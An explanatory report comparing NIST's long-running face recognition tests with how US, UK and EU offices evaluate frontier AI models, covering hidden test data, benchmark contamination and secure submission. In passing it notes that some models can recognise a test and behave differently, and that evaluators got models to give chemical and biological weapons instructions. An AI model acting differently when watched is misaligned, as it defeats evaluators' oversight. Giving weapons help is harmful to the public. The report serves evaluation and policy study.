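# NIST's face recognition testing as a model for government evaluation of frontier AI

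## NIST's face recognition tests and the offices that test frontier AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tested commercial face recognition software since 2000. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it does not share with them. It then publishes each product's error rates under the developer's name, but does not certify or reject products. The program was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023 and is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). NIST says its purpose is to help US government and law enforcement agencies determine where and how they can best use the technology.

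Since late 2023 governments have also set up offices to test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These offices have had about three years to develop a method, compared with 25 years for face recognition testing. The American office is part of NIST. The question is which features of the face recognition tests also work for general-purpose models, which do not, and why.

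### What the software does and how it goes wrong

A face recognition algorithm turns a photograph of a face into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face. It computes a similarity score from two templates. The system's operator chooses a threshold, and the system reports a match if the score reaches it. In NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, Greg Fiumara, who leads NIST's fingerprint tests, gives the example of a mobile phone. The phone stores a template from the owner's first scans, makes a new one at each later attempt to unlock it, and unlocks if the two are similar enough.

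Unlocking a phone with face recognition is one-to-one verification, in which the system checks a person's claim to be a particular person. A border kiosk does the same when it compares a traveler's picture with a passport photograph. One-to-many search, or identification, starts without a claimed identity. Police, for example, run a picture of an unknown suspect against a database and get back a list of the people on file with the highest similarity scores.

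The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people in which the score nevertheless reaches the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person in which the score falls short. Write $u_1, \dots, u_N$ for the scores of $N$ same-person pairs (the notation in Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*), $v_1, \dots, v_M$ for the scores of $M$ different-person pairs, and $T$ for the threshold. Then

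$$\text{FNMR}(T) = \frac{\#\{i : u_i < T\}}{N}, \qquad \text{FMR}(T) = \frac{\#\{j : v_j \ge T\}}{M}.$$

Suppose NIST has 10,000 same-person pairs and 1,000,000 different-person pairs. At a given threshold, 50 of the same-person pairs score below it and 100 of the different-person pairs score above it. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is then 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%, and the false match rate (FMR) is 100 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. Raising the threshold might reduce false matches to 10 (1 in 100,000) but increase false non-matches to 90 (0.9%).

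The same algorithm has different error rates at different threshold settings. This is why Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who administered FRVT, says in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that an algorithm's accuracy can't be given as a single percentage. NIST instead plots one error rate against the other across all thresholds on a detection error trade-off curve, a type of graph it devised in the late 1990s.

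The point an operator should choose on that curve depends on the consequences of a mistake. For a phone, Fiumara suggests that letting in a random stranger once in 10,000 attempts and turning away the owner once in 100,000 would be a good balance, but adds that the same false match rate at a busy airport or prison could cause many disruptions a day. In a search for a wanted person, Grother explains in GCN (2018), a high false match rate means more false accusations, and a high false non-match rate means that the system misses people whose photographs are on file.

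Database size also matters a great deal. At the 1-in-10,000 false match rate, searching one photograph against a million people would return about 100 wrong people if each entry counts as a separate comparison. Fiumara accepts this description of a search as many one-to-one comparisons but warns that real search software is considerably more complex. NIST therefore reports two further rates for searches, the false positive identification rate and the false negative identification rate, and states them for a given number of people in the database.

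NIST (2021) also separates two ways of using a search. With the threshold at zero, the system always returns candidates for an investigator to review. With a threshold above zero, it returns only the candidates who score high enough, if there are any. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* (Grother, Micheals and Phillips) treats verification as the special case of a search in which the database holds one person.

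To calculate all of these rates, NIST needs to know only whether the two images in each pair show the same person. It knows this before the test begins, so scoring requires no judgment about whether an answer is good, partly right or dangerous.

### From periodic contests to a continuous test

The face recognition tests grew out of FERET, a government-sponsored research program that collected a database of faces and used it to evaluate laboratory prototypes in 1994, 1995 and 1996. By 2000 companies were selling the technology, and FRVT 2000 measured what their products could do and how much the technology had improved since FERET.

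The tests grew quickly. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002*, the 1996 evaluation used 3,813 images and about 14.5 million comparisons, and FRVT 2000 used 13,872 images and about 192 million. The larger of the two tests in 2002 used 121,589 images and about 15 billion comparisons. Participants had 264 hours to finish, which required at least 15,555 comparisons a second, and nobody could intervene while the software ran. By then the USA PATRIOT Act had assigned NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies. The 2002 test was the first in the series to measure how accuracy changes with database size and the first to break results down by sex and age.

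For some years afterwards, NIST ran a test every two to four years, according to GCN. A company with a new product had to wait for the next round, and the results available to buyers could be several years old. In February 2017 NIST switched to a continuous test. According to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing face recognition vendor test*, developers could submit an algorithm whenever they were ready, but no more than once in 120 days, and NIST would evaluate submissions in the order they arrived. NIST began with verification alone and planned to add one-to-many search once the verification test was running smoothly. The first report came out in June 2017. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), dated July 2019, was the sixteenth edition, an average of about one every seven weeks.

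The continuous test also gave NIST a collection of algorithms to use in other studies. In December 2019 it published a comparison of error rates across demographic groups, covering nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others. Such a study is practical only for an evaluator that already has both the algorithms and the photographs.

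NIST had gradually added tests that had little to do with recognizing people, and in 2023 it split the program in two. According to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*, FRTE kept verification and search, along with a test that combines face and iris data and a demonstration on telling twins apart. A new Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) took over the tests that analyze an image without identifying the person in it, such as estimating age, judging image quality, or detecting a morph (a picture blended from two people's faces). Paravision, a face recognition company, welcomed the change because the public and the press often confuse age estimation with face recognition.

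Four features make the program a candidate model for testing other kinds of AI. First, NIST never gives developers the test photographs, so they cannot train on them. Second, developers submit compiled programs that NIST can run on its own computers without seeing how they work. This protects both the company's product and NIST's images. Third, NIST reports the same error rates year after year, so a buyer can compare an algorithm from 2018 with one from 2025. Fourth, NIST sets no pass mark. It states in its reports that naming a product does not imply recommendation or endorsement, and agencies buying a product must decide which error rates are acceptable.

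### The offices that test frontier AI

The American office opened inside NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed more or less the same, and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would remain part of the agency.

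The other change came after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its current documents use "SI systems" for the same commercial models it used to call AI systems. The evaluations it published up to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

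CAISI works through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The agreements provide for testing models both before and after public release. That month, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on. CAISI also assesses models from rival countries, especially China. By November 2026, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated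 Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

A chemistry test that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI illustrates such an evaluation. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem as 600 expert-written questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, which could be useful to either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. One aim is to learn how much a model's help benefits a novice. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. In most cases, the models still answered questions they had classed as potentially dangerous.

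A model that is more accurate on DualChem is more useful to an honest chemist and, if it does not refuse, to one who intends harm, so the score alone does not show whether an improvement is good. Face recognition has no direct counterpart to this problem, because a lower error rate is simply better for anyone buying the software.

The United States has a separate process for the most advanced cyber capabilities, a classified assessment set up by an executive order in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The government can then ask the developer of a model that meets it for access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get the model. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary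 framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. NIST also keeps FRTE's photographs secret, but it publishes how it computes the scores.

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government as saying at the time that the institute would leave aside bias and freedom of speech and study the most serious risks. In July 2026 it moved into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The institute tests models before and after release, but it relies on companies' cooperation for access before release. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those that have taken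 part.

The AI Security Institute's tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and what models can do when they act on their own. The institute also tests the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with harmful requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its staff of roughly 100 have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and have got models to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. The institute publishes research, but says the sensitivity of the work prevents it from publishing the full scope of its methods.

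The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in January 2024, has legal powers, while the other two offices rely on agreement. It can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their providers and impose sanctions. It has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

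### Where the two kinds of testing differ

These offices have a harder testing job than NIST's face recognition team. A face recognition algorithm does one thing, and its developer can send it to NIST as a file. A frontier model writes code, answers chemistry questions and carries out long tasks with software tools, so evaluators have to choose what to test and how much help to give the model. The company usually keeps the model on its own servers, so evaluators have to send their test questions to the company. Some models can recognize that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Developers also release new versions every few weeks, so a report can quickly become outdated.

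NIST has nevertheless begun to try the older method on general models. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs volunteers' models on hidden data and publishes the results. According to NIST's announcement, the program belongs to its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not to CAISI. The first three tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so for now AITE's hidden-data tests don't cover the cyber, biological and chemical dangers that CAISI tests for.

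## Keeping the test data secret

Sequestered data is test data that an evaluator keeps from developers, such as NIST's face photographs. In Route Fifty, Patrick Grother called it the "gold standard" for testing because it leaves developers fewer opportunities to cheat. With a public database, they can repeatedly adjust an algorithm until it does well on those particular pictures.

### How NIST protects its photographs

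Most of the photographs are by-products of government work. The main mugshot collection in the 2019 study of demographic differences came from routine police bookings in the United States between 2002 and 2017. NIST (2019) extracted it from a larger operational collection, partly by removing images that did not show a face. In 2021 NIST added photographs from airport immigration lanes and from kiosks for registered travelers, which the software has to match to standard portraits. For one 2019 report, NIST used 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people, 3.2 million webcam images, 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs, and 200,000 side views.

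Developers learn what kinds of photographs to expect. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, tell them that the people in the pictures are aged from a few months to at least 90 years, and that the eyes in mugshots and passport-style portraits should be 40 to 300 pixels apart. They don't supply samples, and for one category they couldn't, because the tests include images from child exploitation cases, which are illegal to possess in most jurisdictions.

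NIST also provides no training data and prohibits the software from adapting to the test images. Grother and colleagues give two reasons. First, training a face recognition algorithm takes researchers days or weeks of choosing data, designing the model, running trials and checking the output, so NIST could not do it by feeding pictures to a finished program. Second, NIST wants its tests to resemble real use, and customers almost always run the software without adjusting it to their own photographs. A program that adapted to millions of NIST's mugshots might show a lower error rate than any police department would get from the same product.

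The software may not contact a server either. Without this rule, a program could send the photographs to its developer or get help from a computer elsewhere. If NIST detects an attempt to open a connection, it stops all tests for the organization that submitted the software, deletes that organization's reports and may disclose the violation. The software may also use only main memory unless NIST's specification allows something else.

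These rules stop a developer from training on the test photographs, storing the right answers in advance, copying the photographs during the run, or letting the program learn as it goes. Developers can still train on similar photographs, and Grother and colleagues tell them where to find some, including a public mugshot collection called the Multiple Encounter Dataset (MEDS), a research set of news photographs, and the photo-sharing site Flickr. According to Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18*, NIST also gives qualified researchers 3,248 mugshots for developing and testing identification systems.

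Training on photographs similar to those in the test isn't really cheating. A program that improves on mugshots by training on other mugshots will probably also improve on a police department's, which is what the department wants. The improvement may not carry over to photographs from airport kiosks, but NIST reports error rates separately for different types of image, so a buyer can look up the type it uses.

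A developer could still learn about the hidden photographs indirectly, by submitting one version after another and keeping the changes that reduce the error rate. Partly for this reason, NIST limits how often developers can submit. NIST can guard only its own copy of the photographs. Many of them came from other agencies, so their secrecy also depends on those agencies.

Some researchers object to the collections because the people in the pictures did not consent, Biometric Update reports in *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*. MEDS, for example, contains mugshots from before the subjects' trials and images of dead people, all supplied by the FBI. Keeping the main test collections secret prevents companies from copying them, but the people in them still have no say in how NIST uses their pictures.

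### Contamination in language models

A company would have to get hold of NIST's test photographs before it could train on them, but a language model developer can train on test questions by accident. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and code, much of it from the public internet, where test authors often publish their questions. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. It inflates the score because the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

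This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the fix that the project's programmers adopted. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The evaluator runs software tests that the model has not seen and gives credit only if the code passes all of them. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems, with three experts for each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

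In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found faulty grading and contamination. To check the grading, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark.

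In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the software tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the problem description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

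To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to get the other model to reproduce the problem's details, and another model graded how much it reproduced. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem description. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash Preview needed only the problem's identification code to produce the fix, including the line numbers.

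Contamination helps a model more when the grading is faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django, the software being tested, might have added the parameter around version 4.1. A programmer working only from the description would probably have failed, but GPT-5.2 passed because its training data included information about the later version.

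The audit is good evidence that contamination exists, but it does not measure how many points contamination adds to a model's score. OpenAI does not give the number of contaminated problems for each model. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix when it asked its questions, so it could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but it says it first saw signs of the problem in its own models.

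The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*).

OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro for now, because the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It also suggests that authors who publish questions put them behind a password or add marker strings, so that developers can filter them out of training data. Such markers work only if every developer checks for them, which a hidden test does not require. OpenAI now calls on industry and universities to invest in privately written tests.

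### NIST's hidden-data tests for general models

NIST's AITE program applies this approach to general models. According to its road map (NIST 2026), the program is meant to host tests as a neutral third party, use unpublished data, and measure the state of the art in many tasks and fields. Unpublished data prevents contamination and also allows tests on material that its owners don't want to distribute.

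Organizations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider submits an original dataset that others cannot get, along with a meaningful task to perform on it, and learns how well top models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it performs on a growing number of tasks and how it compares with other models on the same data. Both tracks are open to anyone who accepts the rules. NIST can therefore test on data that no government agency owns, but a data provider may also develop its own models. It would then know the answers to its own test, and the road map does not address this case.

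NIST plans to build the program in four phases. In the first, current phase, it will accept very few additional tests and models, and will use them to work out its procedures with outside partners. In the second, it will accept a small number and focus on a wider range of tasks and evaluation methods. The third phase is for large numbers of tests and models, and the fourth is for continued growth as needs change. The phases have no dates because the timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organizations take part. Early on, NIST will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and by their expected impact. It will test models in the order they arrive.

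NIST eventually wants its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, run automatically, and be secure enough for controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified. In the AITE FAQ, NIST already promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, but it isn't clear how much of that security is in place.

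The publication rules resemble those of the face recognition tests. For each eligible model, NIST will publish the model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and a measure of uncertainty. According to the *AITE Overview*, NIST will also identify the organizations behind all submitted systems and update its summary reports at least once a year. As with FRTE, NIST says publication is not an endorsement. It also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, because the program has few datasets and tasks so far.

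One of the three image tests concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap individual electrons and may be useful in quantum computing. Researchers tune them by changing voltages and reading the electrical response from a chart. In the test plan, NIST (2026) gives the model 641 small pieces of such charts, one at a time, and asks for three probabilities: that the piece shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. The metric is the mean squared error,

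$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(p_{ij}-q_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the model's probability for state $j$ in image $i$, $q_{ij}$ is the reference probability and $n$ is 641. A perfect model scores 0. If the reference answers are certain, a model that confidently picks a wrong state every time scores 0.67. To make the reference answers, NIST used an algorithm that turns each chart into a line drawing and computes the probabilities from its geometry. Four specialists then checked all of the labeled charts independently.

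The genomics test is about variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. Software that lists variants makes mistakes, so experts have to check the lists. NIST (2026) gives the model 10,000 images of small regions of the genome, each with a text listing the region's variants, and asks whether the whole list is correct. The score is the average of two error rates: how often the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and how often it rejects a correct one. Most of the genome contains no variants, so NIST selected difficult regions.

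The public safety test uses still frames from scripted videos, most of them filmed from a distance. NIST (2026) shows the model three frames at a time, 3,000 sets in all, and asks whether they contain evidence of a public safety event. It combines the two kinds of mistake in a detection cost function,

$$C_{\text{Det}} = C_{\text{Miss}}\,P_{\text{Event}}\,P_{\text{Miss}} + C_{\text{FA}}\,(1-P_{\text{Event}})\,P_{\text{FA}}.$$

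Here $P_{\text{Miss}}$ is the share of real events that the model fails to report, and $P_{\text{FA}}$ is the share of uneventful sets in which it raises a false alarm. $C_{\text{Miss}}$ and $C_{\text{FA}}$ are the penalties for a miss and a false alarm, and $P_{\text{Event}}$ is the assumed frequency of real events. NIST sets $C_{\text{Miss}}$ at 1, $C_{\text{FA}}$ at 20 and $P_{\text{Event}}$ at 1%, which gives $C_{\text{Det}} = 0.01\,P_{\text{Miss}} + 19.8\,P_{\text{FA}}$.

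NIST then divides this by the cost of the best system that ignores the pictures. A system that always answers "no" misses every event and costs 0.01, and one that always answers "yes" costs 19.8, so NIST divides by 0.01:

$$C_{\text{Norm}} = P_{\text{Miss}} + 1980\,P_{\text{FA}}.$$

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always answers "no" scores 1.

These weights are odd for a public safety test. They treat having a dispatcher look at three harmless pictures as 20 times worse than missing an emergency, although NIST warns in the same plan that a slow response can lead to deaths. If missing an emergency were 20 times worse instead, the multiplier would be 4.95 rather than 1980. The test is also too small for these weights. It has at most 3,000 uneventful sets, so a single false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the normalized score. If half the sets are uneventful, one false alarm adds 1.32,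 and the model does worse than one that always answers "no". NIST's explanation of the normalization still refers to matching a "target individual", which suggests that NIST took the formula from an earlier test of recognizing people.

The evaluation period opened in August 2026. In the middle of that month, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed no company's model and had one entry for each test, all from a system called "Example Model 1". NIST dates these submissions May 1, before the program's launch, and describes the model only as open source and released in the fall of 2025. The table compares its scores with those a system could get without looking at the images, which can be calculated from the scoring formulas.

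| Test | Trials | Metric | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or lower |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5 |
| Public safety | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 1 if normalized, 0.01 if not |

In all three tests, a lower score is better. On quantum dots, the example model did worse than a system that always gives each state a probability of one third. On genome variants, it did worse than a coin toss. The results page does not specify whether the model's public safety score of 0.0688 is the normalized or the raw cost. If it is the normalized cost, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events, which is a good result. If it is the raw cost, the model raised false alarms in about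 0.3% of uneventful sets and did about seven times worse than a system that always answers "no". The score is more likely to be the normalized cost, because NIST calls that the final metric in its test plan.

The example model's results show that NIST can run the tests and score the answers, but not whether companies will take part. Buyers also can't make comparisons with only one anonymous model. NIST created or collected the data for all three tests in April 2026, after the example model's release, so the model could not have trained on these images even if they had been public. Secrecy will matter more for models trained later.

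### DualChem and classified testing

CAISI also uses hidden questions, including the DualChem chemistry set it developed with Scale AI. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those questions than on new ones of the same kind. Scale therefore held back the data and tried to make sure no model had seen anything like it. Reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked the questions. DualChem came out of a research agreement between Scale and the government, announced in February 2025, and the government chose the subject.

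This arrangement protects the data less than the one for face recognition. NIST alone runs the face recognition tests, whereas Scale helped to write DualChem, ran the models on it, and sells evaluation services to both government and private customers. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, Scale has to send the questions there. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a pilot that tries to avoid this by using cryptographically secure environments. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluation methods that keep data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

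CAISI's agreements with the companies also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Classified tests can include questions that a contractor without clearance could not write or read.

### Whether the government has enough test material

Government agencies photograph faces in their ordinary work, at every booking and many border crossings. They usually record whose face it is, so NIST gets both the test item and the correct answer at little extra cost. The government has no comparable advantage in text, because AI companies have trained on far more of it and it doesn't come with correct answers. For many questions about language models, such as how persuasive one is, experts may not even agree on what a correct answer would be.

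NIST's record with other kinds of data is also mixed. It once issued a collection of handwriting in which the training samples came from Census Bureau employees and the test samples from high school students. Researchers mostly preferred MNIST, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others made by rearranging NIST's data.

This objection is strong against a government test of general knowledge or writing, where NIST would have little to offer that universities and companies lack. It is weaker for the dangers that CAISI studies, because the government has people with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks who can write questions that nobody could find on the internet. Some agencies also hold expert-labeled scientific data. NIST is developing thoroughly studied human genomes as reference materials, with help from the Food and Drug Administration, so that laboratories can check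 the accuracy of their sequencing. For other fields, NIST can borrow data through AITE's data-provider track.

Evaluators of language models also need far fewer test items. NIST needs millions of face comparisons because it measures very rare mistakes. If an algorithm makes a false match once in 100,000 comparisons, a test of 1,000 comparisons will almost certainly contain none. The best models on DualChem got about a third of the questions wrong. With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a strong model from an average one, but not to rank two strong models.

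Replacing questions after they leak or become too easy is the harder problem. Police and border agencies take new photographs every day whether or not NIST needs them, but a new set of chemistry questions takes specialists months of work, and the government has to pay for it each time.

### Errors in hidden questions

Keeping the questions secret also hides mistakes in them. Epoch AI's FrontierMath test consists of several hundred original, very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Nearly all of the problems are unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid.

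After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Such errors can make models look weaker than they are, because an evaluator who grades against a wrong answer marks correct solutions as failures.

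Outsiders had little chance of noticing, because Epoch has published only 12 of the problems. The secrecy wasn't complete either. OpenAI, whose models take the test, funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so it could see questions that independent mathematicians could not.

Publishing the questions does not guarantee that anyone will find the errors. SWE-bench Verified was public from August 2024, and OpenAI's audit came out 18 months later. Epoch found the errors in FrontierMath while keeping the problems private. In both cases, somebody had to pay skilled people to recheck questions that experts had already approved. Hidden tests depend more on the evaluator to do this, because no one else can.

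Face recognition tests are less exposed to this problem because each label only has to identify whose face is in the picture. A mislabeled photograph can still distort the results when error rates are very low, but checking a label does not take the expertise of a research mathematician. NIST checked some of the three AITE tests more thoroughly than others. Four specialists reviewed all the labeled charts for quantum dots. For genome variants, NIST relied on earlier validation of its method and had an expert check a sample. The public safety videos follow scripts, so NIST had a good idea of what was in them before people labeled them.

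DualChem is harder for outsiders to check than FrontierMath. Epoch can publish a dozen mathematics problems without endangering anyone, but CAISI would have to be more careful with questions about making chemical weapons. It could instead ask chemists from other agencies or universities to review the questions under confidentiality rules, and publish how many errors they found.

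## A sealed program on NIST's machines, or a model on the company's servers

NIST can keep its test photographs secret because developers send it their software. With most frontier models, an evaluator has to send the questions to the company instead. This difference affects who learns the questions, whether the system can change during the test, and how closely an evaluator can examine the system.

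### How a developer submits an algorithm to NIST

A developer must first sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021). It requires signatures from someone who can commit the organization and someone who knows the software in detail, though the same person may fill both roles. NIST wanted the paper originals sent by post with business cards attached. Entry is free and open to organizations worldwide, but Grother and colleagues require an organizational email address and a "non-trivial web presence". The signatories accept that NIST will publish the results under the organization's name. They can withdraw without a mention in the report only until NIST receives the software, so a company can't see a bad result and then quietly drop out.

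The developer then fits its software to an interface that NIST publishes, a list of functions with fixed names and inputs that NIST's test program will call. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) defines three main functions for face verification: `initialize` loads the developer's settings and data, `createFaceTemplate` turns photographs into a template, and `matchTemplates` compares two templates and returns a similarity score. For a 2024 test on video, NIST released a draft interface in January, took public comments for about five weeks and published the final version in March.

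NIST calls this interface an API. AI companies use the same term for a service that lets customers send requests to a model on the company's servers. NIST's interface runs entirely on NIST's computers, so calling one of its functions sends nothing to the developer.

The developer delivers compiled libraries without source code, which is called a black-box submission. The package also includes data files, such as the parameters the algorithm learned in training. Each library's name contains the developer's name and a three-digit number that rises by one with every submission, as in `libfrvt_11_acme_007.so`. NIST publishes the results under that name and number.

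Before sending its library to NIST, the developer runs it on the images in NIST's validation package. NIST later runs the same images on its own computers and compares the output. The templates and scores should be identical. If they aren't, NIST sends the developer a list of the differences, and the developer can fix the program or ask NIST to go ahead anyway. The check protects the developer from a poor result caused only by running the program on an unfamiliar machine. The validation images need not resemble the real test images, so they reveal little about the test.

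Next the developer signs the package with its own private key and encrypts it with NIST's public key, so that only NIST, which holds the matching private key, can open it. NIST explains that the signature shows the software belongs to the organization that submitted it. To stop an impostor from substituting a different key, the developer writes a short fingerprint of its public key on the signed agreement, and NIST rejects software that doesn't match. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), the developer then supplies a download link, which can point to an ordinary service such as Google Drive.

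NIST validates the submission, times it, runs the full evaluation, then writes and publishes a report. A program that fails at one step doesn't reach the next. NIST's test program reads the photographs, passes the pixels to the developer's functions and collects the templates and scores. NIST stores the templates in the developer's own format.

The software also has to be fast. In the 2023 interface, the median time on one processor core can be at most 1.5 seconds to make a template and 0.1 milliseconds to compare two. Until March 2021, the limit for a comparison was 5 milliseconds. A million comparisons on one core would take 83 minutes at the old limit and 100 seconds at the new one. If a program is too slow or crashes, NIST stops the test and asks for a better version.

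*Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) sets further rules for the running program. It must run without an operator, a license check or a change of settings, and keep working for at least six months. It must also give the same output for the same input, whatever it processed earlier, and NIST tests for this. The 2017 plan included a training step, limited to 12 hours for 6,000 images, but the 2023 interface has no function for it.

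### What NIST and the developer can see

NIST sees a program's scores, speed, file sizes and memory use. It agrees to treat the software as confidential business information, not to share it without permission, and to use it only to run the test, or rerun it if errors turn up. In the rules for an older fingerprint test, NIST told companies "we do not want to know proprietary information" and asked them not to send source code.

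The developer sees the interface, a description of the kinds of photographs, the validation images and its own results, but not the test photographs. Neither side has to trust the other much, because NIST runs the program itself and the developer knows from the validation check that NIST is running it correctly.

The tested program is also a fixed file, so NIST can run it again if it finds a mistake in its own scoring. If NIST obtains new photographs, it can test an existing algorithm on them and be sure that only the photographs have changed.

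But the 2021 agreement lets companies submit programs that no customer can buy, provided the programs are stable and follow NIST's test plan. So a police department that likes the results for `acme_007` still has to ask the company whether the product it sells contains that version. Tests of hosted AI models usually have the opposite problem, since the evaluator can test the service that customers use but can't keep it from changing.

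### Sending questions to a hosted model

NIST has tried sealed submissions with language models too. In its 2026 GenAI Text Challenge, some teams build systems that write text and others build systems that detect machine-written text. NIST (2026) asks for each system as a container, a package with everything the program needs to run, including the model's parameters. NIST runs the containers on its own servers, with unpublished data and no network connection. Teams must finish training before they submit, and their systems must give identical outputs for identical inputs where possible.

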